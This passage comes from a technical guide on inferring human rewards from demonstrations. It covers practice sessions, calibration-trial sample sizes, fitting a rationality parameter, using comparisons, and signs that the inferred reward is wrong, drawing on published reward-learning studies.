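| Designed environment, allowing for the habit | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Intermediate environment, ignoring the habit | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Intermediate environment, allowing for the habit | 0.31 | 0.38 |

If the model was right, a designer who moves to the intermediate environment and allows for a habit gets 0.38 bits from a run instead of 0.71, a loss of nearly half. A designer who allows for a habit but stays in the designed environment loses only about a quarter.

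The best choice depends on how likely the habits are. If their probability is below about 29%, using the designed environment and ignoring the habits gives the best average result for a single run. Between 29% and 62%, it is better to stay in the designed environment but allow for the habits. Above 62%, it is better to move to the intermediate environment. Within either environment, averaging over both possibilities, habits and no habits, would do at least as well on average as assuming one of them.

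Ignoring the habits becomes harder to justify in a longer study. A designer who starts with two equally likely rewards can gain at most 1 bit in total, but the loss from growing confidence in the wrong reward has no upper limit.

As in Sloman and colleagues' simulations, much of the protection here comes from how behaviour is interpreted. When the habits exist, allowing for them in the designed environment improves the result by 0.47 bits, and then moving to the intermediate environment adds only 0.09 bits. But the designer has to know the direction of the habit, and can't get that from any of the four rules without evidence about how people behave.

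## Running practice, calibration and checks

Every rule for choosing environments needs some evidence about how people behave in them, and gathering it uses sessions that could have gone to demonstrations. Suppose a designer can pay for 150 sessions of one run each. In some, people practise. In others, called calibration trials, the designer assigns the goal so that behaviour reveals a person's errors and not their reward. The rest are demonstrations, in which people pursue their own goals, and only these count as evidence about the reward.

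### How much practice

Practice should stop when behaviour stops changing, which may be well before people are good at the task. If people are still improving during calibration, the calibration trials will overstate the errors in later demonstrations. The designer can track completion times and wrong turns in blocks of practice runs and stop when two consecutive blocks look alike. With small blocks, however, only large changes will be detectable.

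Researchers have usually set the amount of practice more simply. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, gave 14 robotics experts ten minutes to get to know a driving task. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues let participants practise as often as they liked, but people may feel ready before their behaviour has settled. The 12 participants in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) answered 50 practice questions and then two rounds of 100, so a fifth of the questions were practice. The same share here would be 30 sessions.

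Practice with a set goal can teach a habit that later looks like a preference. If every practice run in the two-route example ends on the left, people may keep turning left when they are free to choose. As the earlier calculation showed, a designer who ignores such a habit can become nearly certain of the wrong reward.

The designer can reduce this risk by assigning practice goals in random order or using goals that are not among the candidates. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, people practised with questions about a robot's distance from a laptop, then answered questions about its distance from a person and a stove in another environment. To check for a leftover habit, the designer can give two groups opposite practice goals and compare their demonstrations. Estimating the difference to within 0.2 could require 48 people in each group, so a small study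 would detect only a strong habit.

Practice that differs too much from the real task may not transfer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to compare clips of behaviour by a particular rule, such as which clip earned more reward. The training worked, but when people in a follow-up had to apply what they had learned in a new domain, their answers no longer followed one of the rules at all. The researchers think the task may have been too tiring, but it still seems safer to vary the goals in practice and keep the controls and the rules of movement the same.

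### How many calibration trials

In a calibration trial, the designer tells the person which goal to pursue in the designed environment and records whether they do what the demonstrator model predicts. If a share p of trials depart from the model, the 95% margin of error after n independent trials is about

d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

For a rate near one half, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so a margin of 0.1 requires 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 96 trials, and a margin of 0.2 requires 3.84 × 0.25/0.04, or about 24.

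| Margin of error | Calibration trials | Left from 150 sessions | Left if 30 go to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96 | 54 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 126 | 96 |

The number of trials needed for a margin of 0.1 is highest, at 96, when half of trials depart from the model. If only a tenth do, 35 are enough. But trials from the same person are rarely independent. If each person contributes eight trials and any two of those trials have a correlation of 0.2, the designer needs 2.4 times as many, or about 230 instead of 96.

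The designer also has to count departures from the best route separately for each goal. Suppose people in the two-route example go left out of habit half the time. They depart from the best route in 2.5% of trials when the assigned goal is on the left and in 52.5% when it is on the right. A designer who pooled the trials would find a rate of 27.5% and might treat it as random error. The evidence would then favour the wrong reward for people who want to go right.

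A margin of 0.1 for each of two goals would take up to 192 trials, more than the whole budget, but the designer can often manage with fewer. With 24 trials for the right-hand goal and a true habit of 50%, the margin of 0.2 means estimates between about 29% and 71%. At either end of that range, demonstrations would favour the true reward on average. Using 24 trials for each goal and 30 sessions for practice leaves 72 demonstrations.

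### Dividing the sessions when the reward is a number

Estimating how much someone values a goal takes more precision. In the earlier example, estimates from single demonstrations in the designed environment had a variance of 0.4 and a bias of 0.3. The designer knows the assigned value in calibration trials, so they can use the average error over m trials to estimate the bias, then subtract it from the estimate based on n demonstrations. If calibration trials have the same variance and bias as the demonstrations, the remaining squared error is 0.4/n + 0.4/m.

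| Calibration trials | Demonstrations | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.093 |
| 24 | 126 | 0.020 |
| 75 | 75 | 0.011 |
| 96 | 54 | 0.012 |

An even split is best under these assumptions, but most of the improvement comes from the first 24 calibration trials. With 30 practice sessions and an even split of the other 120, the error rises from 0.011 to 0.013. Practice would therefore have to reduce the variance by at least a fifth to offset this increase. It may still be worthwhile if the bias would otherwise change between calibration and demonstration. Mixing calibration and demonstration trials in random order also helps with this, though people then have to keep track of whose goal they are pursuing.

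### Whether people pursue assigned goals as they pursue their own

If the bias with assigned goals differs by 0.1 from the bias with people's own goals, subtracting the assigned-goal bias leaves an extra squared error of 0.01, however many trials are run. That would nearly double the error under the even split. The difference is hard to measure because the designer doesn't know the right answer when people pursue their own goals.

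Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume they can "incept" a reward into a person's head. Their participants saw a list of what each colour of square was worth, along with a running score. The score could make people more accurate than they would be when pursuing their own goals, which have no score. But having to look up a colour's value under time pressure could make them less accurate. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) conveyed an assigned reward for a robot carrying a mug by listing four objectives, such as staying away from the laptop, and showing three example movements. Examples may make the goal clearer, but people can also copy them without understanding the goal.

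A person's own preferences can also affect calibration trials. Someone who dislikes lava may avoid it even when the assigned reward has no penalty for it, and the designer would then record a real preference as an error. Paying people according to the assigned reward should reduce this problem, but it may make them try harder than they do in demonstrations.

People may also change their behaviour because a machine is learning from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach a system desired norms when they believed their answers would shape it. Calibration trials would not reveal this change in behaviour if people followed the assigned goal.

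One way around these difficulties is to use a part of the reward that the designer already knows. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 study in which Milliken and Hollinger estimated people's driving skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. In a maze, collisions during demonstrations could similarly show how well people control their movements while they pursue their own goals, but would not reveal a habit of turning left.

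### Fitting a reliability parameter or learning a whole planner

The designer can use calibration trials to fit one number, such as β, or to learn a complete model of how the person plans. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons (choosing the better of two routes) and emergency stops. In their simulations, five responses to each of four assigned rewards were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. Inferences made with the estimated β were nearly as good as those made with the true β.

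Some of the simulated people made systematic errors. Fitting β helped when they were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic about where their actions would lead. When they were both short-sighted and too focused on intense moments, the average loss fell from 0.37 with β fixed at 1 to 0.11 with a fitted β, on a scale where behaving at random loses 1. With a perfect model of the errors, it was 0.05.

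With optimistic people, the fitted β also varied between assigned rewards. A designer can look for the same pattern in calibration data, because a β that changes with the goal suggests that the errors aren't simply noise. A stable β is weaker evidence that they are, since β was also stable for extremely short-sighted people, whose rewards remained hard to infer.

If calibration gives only a rough estimate of β, Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. When a person always chooses the best option, the true reward still fits their choices as well as any other reward does, even if β is set too low. In their simulations, underestimating β did little harm to the behaviour that followed from the inferred reward, although it made the reward values less accurate.

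Seven people then took part in a test with real errors. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards on a grid of coloured squares. The controls for demonstrations were slippery and the marker moved six times a second, while people could take as long as they liked over comparisons. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tried to infer the fifth. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The 35 tests came from only seven people, so the last p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

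In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planning process. An observer cannot separate a person's reward from their bias using behaviour alone, so one of the paper's methods starts with tasks where the reward is known. The researchers trained a neural network, built to imitate step-by-step planning, to predict behaviour in these tasks from the reward. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the other tasks.

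They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in random grids of 196 squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the chance of slipping, and half of them also chose with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the reward a planner earned by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| How the method models the demonstrator | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
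|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Exact planner, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But with an optimal demonstrator, the network's approximations lowered its score by about 11 percentage points compared with an exact planner, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this kind of loss is much larger than the benefit of learning. The learned network looks better in their averages. The exact planner did well with every demonstrator without added noise, including the biased ones, but very badly with some of the noisy ones. Getting the amount of noise right may therefore matter more than modelling every bias, at least in these grids.

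The method needs far more data than a study with 150 sessions can provide. Shah and colleagues used 7,000 tasks with known rewards and gave the network the demonstrator's full policy in each, which is more information than a single run provides. They also assumed that demonstrators plan in the same way across similar environments, which they call a strong assumption for people, who may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. That possibility is a reason to run calibration trials in the designed environment itself.

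Later researchers have learned corrections without modelling the planner. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) trained a system to predict the right corrections of a robot from a person's poor ones, and report a 63% improvement. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, and it came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. But the network must be trained on behaviour from the same distribution as the behaviour it is later used on. A designer who trained such a network on assigned goals in the familiar maze would have no guarantee that it would correctly infer people's own goals in the designed one.

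### When to stop asking for demonstrations

If calibration trials show that people know what they want but can't carry it out, the designer can switch to comparisons, which don't require people to control anything or predict where their actions will lead. In the two-route example, a habit that affects half of runs reduces the information from a demonstration from 0.714 bits to 0.228. A comparison that people answer correctly 90% of the time gives 1 − h(0.9), or 0.531 bits. Comparisons therefore give more information than demonstrations once the habit affects more than about one run in eight.

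Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when people are equally unreliable at both. An unreliable demonstrator often picks one of the many routes that reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can leave those routes out. When people are reliable, demonstrations are more informative because they involve a choice among many more options.

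Comparisons also need calibration trials because people can make errors when judging routes. Someone who plans short-sightedly may judge routes the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that people might prefer the route that earned more or the one with better decisions. These can differ when one route starts in a luckier position or ends just before a large reward.

The designer can still choose the environment in which to show the routes. *CRED* (2026) tested this with people who followed instructions that defined a true reward. In a tabletop task, the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97 for CRED, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but CRED did significantly better than both in a navigation task.

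He and Dragan go further and ask people to revise the reward function itself. Their program works with an engineer who is writing a reward for a self-driving car:

1. The engineer writes a reward that produces good driving in a few environments.
2. The program treats this reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, using the Boltzmann-rational model to predict which rewards an engineer would write for those environments.
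3. It searches for a new environment that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and shows the engineer how the car would drive there.
4. The engineer revises the reward, and the program repeats the search.

With simulated engineers, this led to better driving in new environments than choosing test environments at random or choosing the ones with the most traffic and obstacles close to the car (p < 0.05). Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

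The 14 robotics experts revised rewards over four rounds. When the program chose the environments, the experts' rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than with the other two ways of choosing them. Nobody knew the true reward, so these counts measure only some kinds of bad driving. The experts all came from the researchers' institution, and people who have never written a reward function would probably find the task much harder.

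An unfamiliar environment causes fewer problems here because the engineer watches the car instead of driving it. But the method requires an accurate simulator and a person who can turn a complaint about the car's driving into numbers. In He and Dragan's method, the engineer can also write a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) found that this took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments.

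### Signs that something has gone wrong

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes over repeated trials | Learning, fatigue or a new shortcut | Extend practice or shorten the sessions, and fit error rates to early and late trials separately |
| Inferred rewards differ between environments | Errors specific to one environment, a missing candidate, or preferences that depend on context | Calibrate in each environment and add candidates before combining the rewards |
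| A near-certain conclusion predicts held-out behaviour badly | β set too high, a one-sided habit, or a true reward that is not on the list | Check which way the departures lean, then change the demonstrator model or the candidates |
| Demonstrators say they misunderstood | Hidden rules, confusing controls or unclear instructions | Explain, let them practise again, and repeat the runs |

Held-out behaviour means runs that the designer doesn't use to infer the reward. Suppose a person wants to go right but turns left out of habit in 60% of runs, and the designer becomes almost certain that they want to go left. The designer's model predicts 19 left turns in 20 held-out runs, but the person makes about 12. If the model were right, the chance of 12 or fewer left turns would be about 3 in a million. The designer was almost certain only because the other candidate reward, for going right, fitted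 the behaviour even worse.

The designer should ask every participant what they thought the rules were, including those whose behaviour looked sensible. Questioning only those who behaved oddly would remove runs that contradict the model but keep runs where a misunderstanding happened to produce behaviour that fits it.

### Errors that appear in every environment

The inferred reward can be wrong even when every environment gives the same estimate. Suppose five mazes each offer a short route across blue tiles and a longer one around them. People don't mind blue tiles, but they wrongly believe the tiles slow them down, so they take the longer route 80% of the time in every maze. With β = 1, the designer infers from each maze that the blue route is worth about 1.4 less than the detour. This estimate correctly predicts that 80% of people will take the detour in a sixth maze. But a robot maximising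 this reward would always take the slower detour, even though people only wanted to arrive sooner.

In Shah and colleagues' results, one version of their method predicted behaviour accurately but inferred useless rewards. This version learned the planner and the rewards together, without known rewards or an initial assumption that people plan well. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved, compared with 62.0% for the version trained on known rewards. Yet a planner that followed the first version's inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the second.

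In the blue-tile example, a calibration trial could reveal the error that the five mazes share. The designer would ask people to reach the exit as quickly as possible and see whether they still avoided the tiles. Some might avoid them out of dislike, so the designer should also tell and show people that the tiles are no slower than the rest of the floor. If they then start crossing the tiles, the detours probably came from the false belief that the tiles were slower.
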